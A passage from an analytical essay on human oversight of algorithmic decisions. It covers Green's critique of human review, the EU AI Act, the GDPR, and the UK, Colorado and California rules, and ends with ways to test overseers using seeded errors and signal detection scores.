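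Oversight also shifts blame to people lower in the organisation, as in Elish's crumple zones. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective made a serious mistake, but he had not chosen to buy the system or to use it almost exclusively on Black suspects.

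Better training cannot answer the last part of Green's argument, which is that even overseers who caught every error would not prevent the harm from a system whose purpose is unjust, such as one that expands surveillance. They would make the system harder to oppose, because its owners could cite excellent quality control. Someone who considers police facial recognition legitimate will not be persuaded by this example, but the argument applies to any use that is wrong in itself.

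### Evidence and approval before adoption

Green proposes a two-stage process in which an agency must justify both the algorithm and its oversight before using them in high-stakes decisions. He does not want governments to remove human overseers or to give up algorithms.

In the first stage the agency writes a report. It must show that the use crosses no "red line", meaning a use so harmful that no accuracy or oversight could make it acceptable. It then assesses how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm deserves trust. Trust depends on transparency and on tests of accuracy and fairness, with a higher standard where mistakes do more harm. Green combines the two assessments as follows:

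| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, mainly or alone; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone | People decide, mainly or alone; the algorithm helps only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

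If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also present evidence that they can oversee it and that decisions improve as a result. Until then, oversight is assumed not to work. Green suggests quick laboratory experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the professionals who will use the system. After adoption, the agency keeps monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

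In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires a department that wants surveillance technology to report on it, face a public meeting and win a city council vote. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

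Under this proposal, DWP would have had to test whether its employees could tell honest applicants from fraudulent ones before relying on them as "the ultimate safeguard" for benefit advances.

### Can better design answer the critique?

Corrêa and colleagues count Green among the sceptics, but they accept much of his evidence. They agree that overseers often defer too readily and that explanations can backfire, and they call oversight "not a panacea". They still consider oversight crucial and blame many of its failures on how organisations and lawmakers arrange it.

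Corrêa and colleagues' main complaint about the AI Act is that it leaves most of the technical choices about oversight to the provider, who develops the system, although the deployer, who uses it, knows the setting. A provider may not foresee which groups a hiring tool will disadvantage in a particular town. The Act does not require providers and deployers to design oversight together before first use, and it does not explicitly mention organisational measures. The burden then falls on the appointed overseer, "the last and weakest link". Corrêa and colleagues want providers and deployers to cooperate from the beginning, and deployers to work out and test the overseer's tasks before assigning them.

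Green thinks that design can improve oversight somewhat, and he considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. The remaining dispute is over who bears the risk while researchers find out what works. Corrêa and colleagues would keep the oversight requirement and improve it, whereas Green would keep an unproven combination of person and algorithm out of use. Green has the stronger case on catching errors, because the example of the teacher with time to talk to a student shows what a person can do in good conditions but is weak evidence about officials with a quota. His evidence has less force against the argument from responsibility, since someone still needs to answer for the result even if overseers catch few errors.

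More recent research suggests that tests before adoption are necessary but insufficient. In Spatola's experiments, described in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), people who got direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more over time. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. An agency that tested its overseers only in their first week could therefore approve an arrangement that fails within months. Spatola recommends testing overseers again after repeated exposure to the system.

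Robodebt exposes a weakness in Green's remedy. The scheme had Cabinet approval, and the royal commissioner found that the ombudsman, the information commissioner's office and the appeals tribunal had not effectively hindered it. Institutions can rubber-stamp proposals, much as officials can rubber-stamp individual cases. The publication Green insists on would have helped, because welfare lawyers could have read about averaging and objected. But the department was willing to mislead Cabinet, so it might have misled the public too.

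### Doubts among financial regulators

By 2026 some regulators had begun to raise practical doubts about keeping a human in the loop. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered retaining overall accountability more important than keeping a human in the loop. Banks and insurers had raised similar doubts at roundtables in late 2025. The Bank of England's summary of those meetings (2026) recorded the view that AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, challenge the whole concept. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system as a whole may do.

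Firms have an interest in cheaper controls, so their enthusiasm for fewer human checks should be discounted somewhat. The officials' position is easier to defend, at least on responsibility, because a bank's board can answer for a trading system even if no employee could follow each trade. It offers less to someone wrongly refused a loan, because the board, though accountable, will not read her file. The European Banking Authority was meanwhile pressing for more attention to the human role. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reported, also in May, that the EBA had been meeting national authorities to ensure that bankers adequately oversaw the work they were handing to AI.

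### Which uses should come first?

No organisation has enough skilled people to check everything, so it has to decide where oversight matters most. The natural starting point is how severe the harm could be. Canada's federal rules, for instance, require a human to make the final decision where the likely impact is high or very high. Two other properties of a harm matter nearly as much as its severity.

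The seriousness of a harm depends partly on whether anyone can reverse it. A benefit advance that arrives a day late is less serious than a refusal, and a refusal that the department corrects within a week is less serious than an untreated bleed. Refunds can make a harm look more reversible than it is. Robodebt's victims eventually got money back, but Information Age reported that some had taken out loans or used up retirement savings to pay.

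The other is whether anyone would detect it. Review on request cannot help with a harm that nobody notices, such as a missed bleed or a CV that a hiring filter misread, so someone has to check outputs before they take effect or sample them afterwards. Sometimes the victim notices the harm but cannot prove it. Under Robodebt, people had to produce evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

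Engineers use a similar method called failure mode and effects analysis. They score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. This can rank a moderate failure above a catastrophic one. A catastrophic failure that is rare and fairly easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate one scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. An agency that ranks uses of AI this way should therefore give priority to grave and irreversible harms, whatever their total score.

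Giving oversight high priority achieves little if nobody can say when oversight is good enough. Suppose a manager who must provide "appropriate" oversight has to choose between hiring two more reviewers and meeting a deadline. She can keep her one reviewer, meet the deadline and call the result appropriate. With a pass-or-fail criterion, she would know in advance that one reviewer was too few.

The inequality above sets a minimum standard for catching errors. If 1% of outputs are wrong, overseers catch 80% of them, and a missed error is 20 times as harmful as a needless override, then overseers can overturn at most about 16% of correct outputs before they do net harm. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the limit falls to 0.8%. The other arguments need their own criteria. An inspector can test for responsibility by asking whether a named person has the power to suspend the system, and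 for respect by asking whether someone with authority to depart from the rule considered what the applicant said. Before it buys the system, the agency also has to decide what will happen if oversight fails these tests, because afterwards it will have a contract to honour and reason to explain away a bad result.

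## What do laws now require?

Some laws require an organisation that uses a risky AI system to provide a human overseer or reviewer. Others cover only decisions in which no person is meaningfully involved. Green's worry about people who approve everything is most serious under the second kind of law, because adding a nominal reviewer can remove a protection that the person affected would otherwise have had.

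Hiring can fall under all five of the laws compared here, so one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a company uses a model to score 300 job applicants from 0 to 100 and gives a recruiter two hours to choose 50 to interview. She sees the scores, can open any CV and can invite whomever she likes, but she has an average of 24 seconds per applicant. The company rejects an applicant who scored 41. Whether the recruiter's review satisfies a given law depends on who must review, what knowledge, time and authority the reviewer needs, and who has to prove that she had them.

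### The EU AI Act, point by point

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. Providers must design these systems and their interfaces so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether from intended use or foreseeable misuse. For example, if a provider sells its model as an aid to reading CVs but can foresee that busy recruiters will sort by score and stop reading, its oversight measures must address that too.

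Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the hiring tool could hide each score until the recruiter has recorded her own opinion, or its instructions could limit how many applications she reviews per hour.

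Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar.

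The recruiter has the authority to override, and good instructions could give her the knowledge. But the list does not mention time, so a provider could meet every point and still sell the tool to an employer who allows 24 seconds per applicant. An inspector could reply that nobody can "effectively" oversee the tool at that pace, but would have to base the case on that one general word. The clause on automation bias is also modest because it covers only awareness of the bias, and Green's evidence suggests that people who know about the bias still show it.

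### Two people for a biometric match

The most concrete rule in the article, paragraph 5, covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The additional person helps more if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3). But suppose one false match in ten involves a lookalike who would fool anyone. If each checker's overall error rate is still 30%, she wrongly confirms about 22% of the other false matches. Both will then confirm 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.22², or about 14% of all false matches. The rule also causes more true matches to be rejected. If each checker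 independently rejects 10% of true matches, the pair will reject 19%.

The word "separately" should keep one checker from copying the other. However, an explanatory recital in the Act allows one of the checkers to be the person operating the system. It also accepts an automatic log entry as a possible record of the two checks, although a log shows only that two people clicked, not that each compared the faces.

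The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A government can therefore remove the check in settings where a false match can do some of its worst damage, as the wrongful arrest in Detroit showed.

### The deployer's duties and the new dates

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Neither article explicitly requires that they be given enough time, and the requirement to support them comes closest. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An employer that uses a high-risk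 system to make or help make decisions about applicants must tell them so.

If the decision significantly harms an applicant, Article 86 lets her ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not entitle her to a new decision by a person.

The provider must document its oversight measures and assess whether the system conforms to the Act. For hiring tools and most other listed uses, it does this assessment itself. European technical standards are supposed to make compliance with the Act's general wording easier to check. Neither article sets a detection rate, so a provider can show that its tool has an override function without showing that anyone uses it well.

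A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit and policing. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The rejected applicant therefore cannot yet rely on Article 14 or 26, and neither can a patient whose scan an AI tool reads.

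A model that scores job applicants from their personal data is high-risk even if a recruiter is involved in the decision. The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring applicants from their personal data is profiling. In draft guidelines from May 2026, the European Commission took the broader view that human involvement does not remove high-risk status. Commission guidelines do not bind the courts, even in final form, but this view must be right. The Act requires an overseer because a system is high-risk, so the requirement would defeat itself if appointing one made the system low-risk.

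### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The applicant can already use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state her view and contest the decision.

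The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company can avoid it by involving a human. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities tried to narrow this exception by insisting that human involvement be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The recruiter has the authority, but if she never opened the CV of the applicant who scored 41, she considered only the score, and the company would struggle to call that human involvement. The company must also be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR, so it cannot wait for the applicant to prove that nobody read the CV.

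In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited another way around the rules on automated decisions. A lender had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, supplied a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

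The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duties under Article 22, and the lender would not know enough about the score to explain it. The ruling therefore puts some responsibility on the company that understands the model. By the same reasoning, the firm that scored the 300 applicants might also be making decisions about them, although the Court ruled only on credit scores.

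The Court did not say how much a lender must rely on a score for that reliance to count as "strongly". Suppose a lender refuses 97 of every 100 applicants whose score is below 50. We could not tell from that rate alone whether its staff are obeying the score or reading the files and honestly agreeing with it. Someone would have to test what the same staff decide when they cannot see the score, and few lenders have any reason to try that.

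### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK has relaxed its limits on automated decisions but kept the right to human intervention. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they inform people about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity.

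A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling. That helps the applicant, because a model produced a profile of her and the recruiter added very little. But the Act does not specify how much knowledge or time a person needs for their involvement to be meaningful. Ministers can issue regulations on which cases qualify.

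The Joint Committee on Human Rights' September 2026 warning about humans in the loop therefore concerned the statute's central term. A committee report does not change the law, but this one gives ministers a reason to use their power. They could start with Crick's point about how much time a reviewer has.

Even when an employee sincerely checks a system's output, this test can leave people without the safeguards for automated decisions, as DWP's benefit advances show. When an employee refuses a flagged request, the employee's involvement is probably meaningful, in which case the safeguards do not apply. The flag itself is fully automated, but for applicants who are later paid, the short delay may not count as a significant effect. The safeguards could therefore apply in none of these cases, despite the age pattern in the department's flags. A challenge to that pattern would have to rest on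 other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

### Colorado's presumption that the score mattered

In May 2026 Colorado replaced a 2024 AI law that had never taken effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. An output does this if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A company therefore cannot avoid the law just by leaving the final decision to a person. The law exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reader, as well as many uses in fraud prevention. The fraud-prevention exemption might cover a model like DWP's, even though the law applies to decisions about public benefits.

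It is hard to establish whether a score of 41 influenced the recruiter, who may not know herself. Colorado's attorney general addressed this in rules he adopted on 19 November. Staney (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters. The rules presume that a tool's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision.

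The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and subject expertise to conduct her own review. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. She cannot rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else. The recruiter with 24 seconds per applicant would be close to this second case. Of the five laws, only Colorado's lists the reviewer's time as something to examine.

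Decisions against a tool's output can show that the output did not dictate the outcome, but not that the review was good. Suppose a tool makes 200 recommendations and ten are wrong. A careful recruiter overrides eight of the ten and two of the 190 correct ones, so she disagrees with the tool ten times. A careless colleague overrides the same eight and 19 correct ones, so she disagrees 27 times. The colleague's record contains nearly three times as much evidence of independence, although her review is worse.

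If the company rebuts the presumption, the law does not cover its use of the tool, and the applicant loses the rights that come with coverage. If the company fails to rebut it, the company must provide those rights, but this failure is not a finding that it discriminated.

### What a rejected applicant in Colorado can ask for

Within 30 days, a company covered by the law must send a rejected applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. Staney reports that the company has 15 days to answer if she asks for more information. If she asks for a human review, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45.

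The statute describes the reviewer's role in unusual detail. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, which for a job would presumably include the CV, and may not default to the system's output. She must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it. These requirements cover most of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access.

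Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. This precaution is sensible because a reviewer who reads an AI summary of the CV could repeat the mistake she is supposed to find. It also makes the review slower than the original decision, in which a recruiter may use AI summaries freely.

The company owes a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is a large limit on the right. The review may also come too late. Suppose the company rejects the applicant on 11 January and informs her on 10 February, the last permitted day, and she asks for a review on 15 February. If the 45 days run from her request, the company can take until 1 April, 80 days after the rejection, and by then somebody else may have the job. The review is more useful for an insurance claim or a benefit, which the company or agency can still pay late.

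### Objections to the Colorado rules

Business groups objected most to the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued that it "conflates correlation with causation". In the October draft he was addressing, the presumption applied if a decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool would therefore trigger it. Crenshaw argued that this penalised accuracy and removed a reason to have people review outputs at all.

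He was right that a decision's agreement with the output does not prove that the output influenced it, as the lender with the 97% refusal rate shows. Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption no longer depends on the decision matching the output, and a decision against the output is listed as evidence that can rebut the presumption. This answers the logical objection but hardly helps business, because the presumption now also covers decisions that contradict the score.

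The dispute is about who loses when there are no records. Crenshaw wanted to replace the consistency trigger with a legal standard based on the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent work. Much the same facts would matter under that standard, but without a presumption the attorney general would have to prove that a reviewer had merely followed the score, and the company would hold nearly all the evidence. It seems fairer to put the burden on the company, which decides how much time its recruiters get and can record what they read. The consequence of losing is also moderate, since the company then has to explain the decision and offer a review.

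Crenshaw also considered the draft rule on human review stricter than the statute, which he said requires only a trained reviewer with the authority to override. But the statute's definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output.

The complaint about time is stronger. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, warned in September that companies might have two months or less after the requirements were settled to build a review function, with qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence and a case-tracking system. At the public hearing on 26 October, tech and banking groups repeated the point and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months after publication of the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered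 only a non-binding promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". A hurried company may well appoint reviewers who lack the training the law requires, so a longer transition could have helped applicants too.

Consumer groups thought the October draft was too weak. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, commented jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay that companies could use some provisions to evade responsibility. EPIC's counsel Kara Williams told the hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility".

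The adopted version's rebuttal procedure still gives some grounds for this concern. A company will usually decide for itself, before anyone complains, that its reviewers were independent enough. It will then send no disclosure, and the applicant will have no reason to suspect that a model scored her. She can't sue under the law because only the attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation. The presumption will protect applicants only if the attorney general asks companies for their evidence without waiting for complaints.

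Colorado's attorney general cannot enforce the law for now, because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging it in federal court. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported in April that a magistrate judge had protected companies from investigation and penalties for any alleged violation up to the 14th day after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI, the US Justice Department and the attorney general had jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines in the case. The order concerned the 2024 law, but Staney reported on 3 December that enforcement was still on hold and that the adopted rules were not yet final. If the protection is still in place in January, the attorney general will not be able to penalise a company for reviews it neglected that month, even after the protection ends.

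### California's definition of human involvement

California's new privacy regulations also apply from 1 January 2027, but human involvement takes a decision outside their scope. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists the three requirements for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

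The definition excludes a person who merely approves the system's output. The recruiter knows what a score means and has the authority to ignore it, but in 24 seconds she can hardly analyse the other relevant information. Her employer would therefore have to comply with the regulations if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, has personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's law has no size threshold and covers non-profit organisations.

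A Californian business that the regulations cover must tell people about the technology before using it, including what role a human plays. It must also either let them opt out in favour of another process or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. In hiring, however, a business need not offer either option if it uses the tool solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The applicant who scored 41 might therefore get a notice and information about the score, but no appeal to a person.

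If the company gave the recruiter ten minutes for each applicant, the work would take 50 hours, and she could satisfy all three parts of the definition. The company would then owe applicants no notice under these regulations, even if she still looked at every score. In Colorado, the presumption would still apply to her, and the company would need evidence of what she had read. California's approach gives companies a reasonable incentive to conduct real reviews, because doing so reduces their paperwork. But an applicant who receives no notice cannot tell whether the company gave her application ten minutes or wrongly assumed that 24 seconds was enough.

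California's Senate Bill 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that relied primarily on one would have needed a human reviewer to gather other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations and the employee's work. Senate Bill 947 took up discipline and dismissal again in 2026. A duty to look for independent evidence suits dismissals better than first-round hiring, because an employer has months or years of information about its staff but often only a CV from an applicant.

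The table compares the five laws, with separate rows for Colorado's original decision and its review on request.

| Law | Who reviews | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Overseers whom the deployer assigns; two people for a remote biometric match, with exceptions | The system's capacities and limitations, how to interpret its output, awareness of automation bias | No explicit requirement | To override an output or stop the system | The provider for the design, the deployer for the choice and support of overseers |
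| GDPR, Article 22 | A person involved in the decision; in some cases also a reviewer on request | Competence to assess all relevant data, according to regulators' guidelines | No explicit requirement | To change the decision | The organisation that decides; after SCHUFA, also a credit bureau if lenders draw strongly on its score |
| UK rules, since February 2026 | A person with "meaningful" involvement; otherwise a reviewer on request | No definition in the Act | No definition in the Act | No definition in the Act | The organisation that decides |
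| Colorado, original decision, from January 2027 | The person who makes the decision | Subject expertise and substantial information besides the output | The time reasonably necessary, as evidence for rebuttal | To conduct her own review | The deployer, against a presumption that the score mattered |
| Colorado, review on request, from January 2027 | A trained person whom the deployer designates, without help from AI | Primary evidence, and the output's purpose, limitations, inputs and main factors | A deadline of 45 days, but no minimum per case | To approve, change or override the decision | The deployer, which must keep records for three years |
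| California, from January 2027 | A person involved before the decision | How to interpret and use the output, and any other relevant information | No explicit requirement | To make or change the decision | The business, with no presumption against it |

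## How can an oversight requirement be tested?

An inspector can check that an organisation has appointed and trained an overseer and given her a working stop button. The inspector can also give the overseer a batch of outputs that includes known errors and count how many she catches. Langer and colleagues expect compliance testing under Article 14 of the EU AI Act to fall somewhere between these two approaches.

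### What checklists and experiments prove

According to Langer and colleagues, typical checklist items are that the overseer has been made aware of her tendency to overtrust AI, that she has had adequate training, and that a stop button exists. An auditor can easily verify all this from training records and a short demonstration. A missing item is good evidence of a fault, but a complete list proves only that the arrangement exists. The benefits officer with a quota of 60 flags could pass on every item and still skim 40 files a day. Auditors could add items on the length of shifts or the overseer's skills, but such a list has no natural end.

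Documenting an oversight arrangement can still reveal a fault if it makes people think through who does what. Gaube and colleagues wrote a template for this and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice bad outputs and override them correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, for instance by showing half of the recruiters an explanation with each score. Participants can be professionals who do the work, as in an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. While the AI Act was still a proposal, an opinion article in The Parliament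 Magazine called for randomised trials of oversight as part of the conformity assessment for high-risk systems. The article argued that nobody should use a system in its current form if overseers could not prevent its biases. The adopted Act does not require such trials.

Langer and colleagues note that an experiment needs people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that it usually takes several studies to get a reliable answer on a topic such as explanations. Few small companies could manage that for a hiring tool they bought. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the result is unclear. It would be better to base that decision on how severe the possible harm is, because a well-documented process can produce a clear checklist result even if overseers approve the system's outputs without reviewing them.

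### The draft European standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute DIN published the draft in August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. The draft covers any sector, and DIN says it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The full text costs at least €105.20, but the table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is free and shows what a provider will have to work through. A system that proposes insulin doses for a patient's pump can illustrate the main clauses.

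The provider starts with risk scenarios, such as a faulty blood sensor that leads to an excessive dose. It then considers the reaction timeframe, which for the pump is the time a doctor has between the first sign of trouble and harm to the patient. A separate clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. For example, if the pump delivers each dose a second after calculating it, no doctor can step in, so the provider needs another safeguard, such as a fixed upper limit on the dose. Another clause covers overload and conflict.

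The draft has three categories of oversight measure. In retrospective review, a doctor might read through last week's doses. In alert-triggered intervention, an alarm calls her when a reading looks wrong. In continuous monitoring, a nurse might watch the readings on a ward screen. None of the three titles describes a step where a person approves every output. The clearest example of such a step in the contents is for remote biometric identification, where one clause requires the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" and another covers the independence of the reviewers.

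The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing clause improves on Article 14, which mentions only awareness. But both clauses fit on a single page with the start of the next topic, so they can hardly prescribe a full experiment with sample sizes and pass marks.

The draft also sets requirements for four functions that let a person intervene:

- Disregard: the doctor ignores the proposed dose and decides as if the system had proposed nothing.
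- Override: she enters a different dose, and the pump delivers hers.
- Reverse: she undoes something that has already taken effect. She can restore an earlier pump setting, but she cannot take insulin back out of the patient, so the provider needs to know which effects are irreversible.
- Safe state transition: she brings the system into a condition that does no harm. Cutting off all insulin could itself be dangerous, so the safe state might be a low fixed dose.

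A provider that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act, but only after the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first cited such a standard, on quality management, in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The oversight standard is still a draft. Outsiders also find it hard to follow how these standards are developed. In November Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request matters for oversight because the working group may in effect decide how good an overseer has to be.

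### Spain's "forced errors"

Until the European standards are ready, providers in Spain can use a non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), the country's AI supervision agency. To test for automation bias, AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs (also known as seeded errors) so that evaluators can see how people respond. In one of AESIA's examples, an insulin system proposes an inappropriate dose after abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another, an official has to catch an aid payment that doesn't fit a family's income and needs.

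The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because an error planted during live use could cause a real error. AESIA also wants every high-risk system to have a way to shut it down immediately, and a log of the action the system proposed and the action the person finally took.

AESIA's approach to documentation is less convincing. Its guide lists 32 items that can help a company show compliance, such as manuals, requirements and descriptions of governance. The list includes a manual for the forced-error mode but no results from using it. A hospital could therefore have a complete file without anyone knowing how many wrong doses its doctors caught.

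Unlike the European draft, whose three categories mostly concern monitoring and intervention, AESIA's guide also usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many actions. A provider that designed its product around one document may have to rethink the design for the other.

### Scoring one overseer

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection theory as a way to study how well overseers catch errors. The theory supplies the sensitivity measure d′ described earlier and a measure of response bias, c, which is the overseer's general readiness to override. If H is the detection rate, F the false override rate and z the bell-curve position of a share, then:

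d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models as overseers, describes c as the overseer's threshold for judging work flawed. At c = 0, the overseer misses errors and overturns correct outputs at the same rate. The overseer is reluctant to override when c is positive and quick to override when c is negative.

Suppose an overseer examines 400 outputs, of which 40 are seeded errors. She overrides 28 of the wrong outputs and 36 of the 360 correct ones. Then H = 28/40 = 0.70 and F = 36/360 = 0.10. Since z(0.70) ≈ 0.524 and z(0.10) ≈ −1.282,

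d′ ≈ 0.524 + 1.282 ≈ 1.81

c ≈ −½ (0.524 − 1.282) ≈ 0.38

She can tell wrong outputs from correct ones fairly well, but she wants rather strong evidence before she overrides.

Forty errors is a small sample. The 95% Wilson interval for her detection rate, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a proportion, runs from about 55% to 82%. If a regulator required a rate above 60%, her score of 70% would not be enough to show that she meets it. She would have had to catch 31 of the 40 errors. In a test with 100 seeded errors, 70 catches would be enough, but with one error in every ten outputs, she would have to review 1,000 outputs. At two minutes each, that would take more than 33 hours instead of 13. Even then, an overseer whose true rate is exactly 70% would pass only a little more than half the time.

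The inspector also has to make sure that the other 360 outputs are correct. If the system normally gets 2% wrong, about seven of them will be wrong, and an overseer who spots those seven would lose marks for it.

There is a technical problem with d′ as well. It is supposed to stay the same when someone merely becomes more or less willing to raise an alarm. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this on 31 airport security officers, known as screeners. When the researchers told the screeners to flag bags more readily, their d′ fell, although a mere instruction should not have changed their ability. A likely reason is that prohibited items vary a lot in how hard they are to see, so the evidence for them is more spread out than the formula assumes. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating

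dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

with s = 0.5. The overseer in the example scores about 1.47 on this measure. A more cautious colleague who overrides 20 of the 40 errors and 13 of the 360 correct outputs has practically the same d′, 1.80, but a dₐ of only 1.14. AI errors probably vary in difficulty too, so an inspector who relied on d′ alone might wrongly treat the two as equals.

### From the test to 10,000 outputs a day

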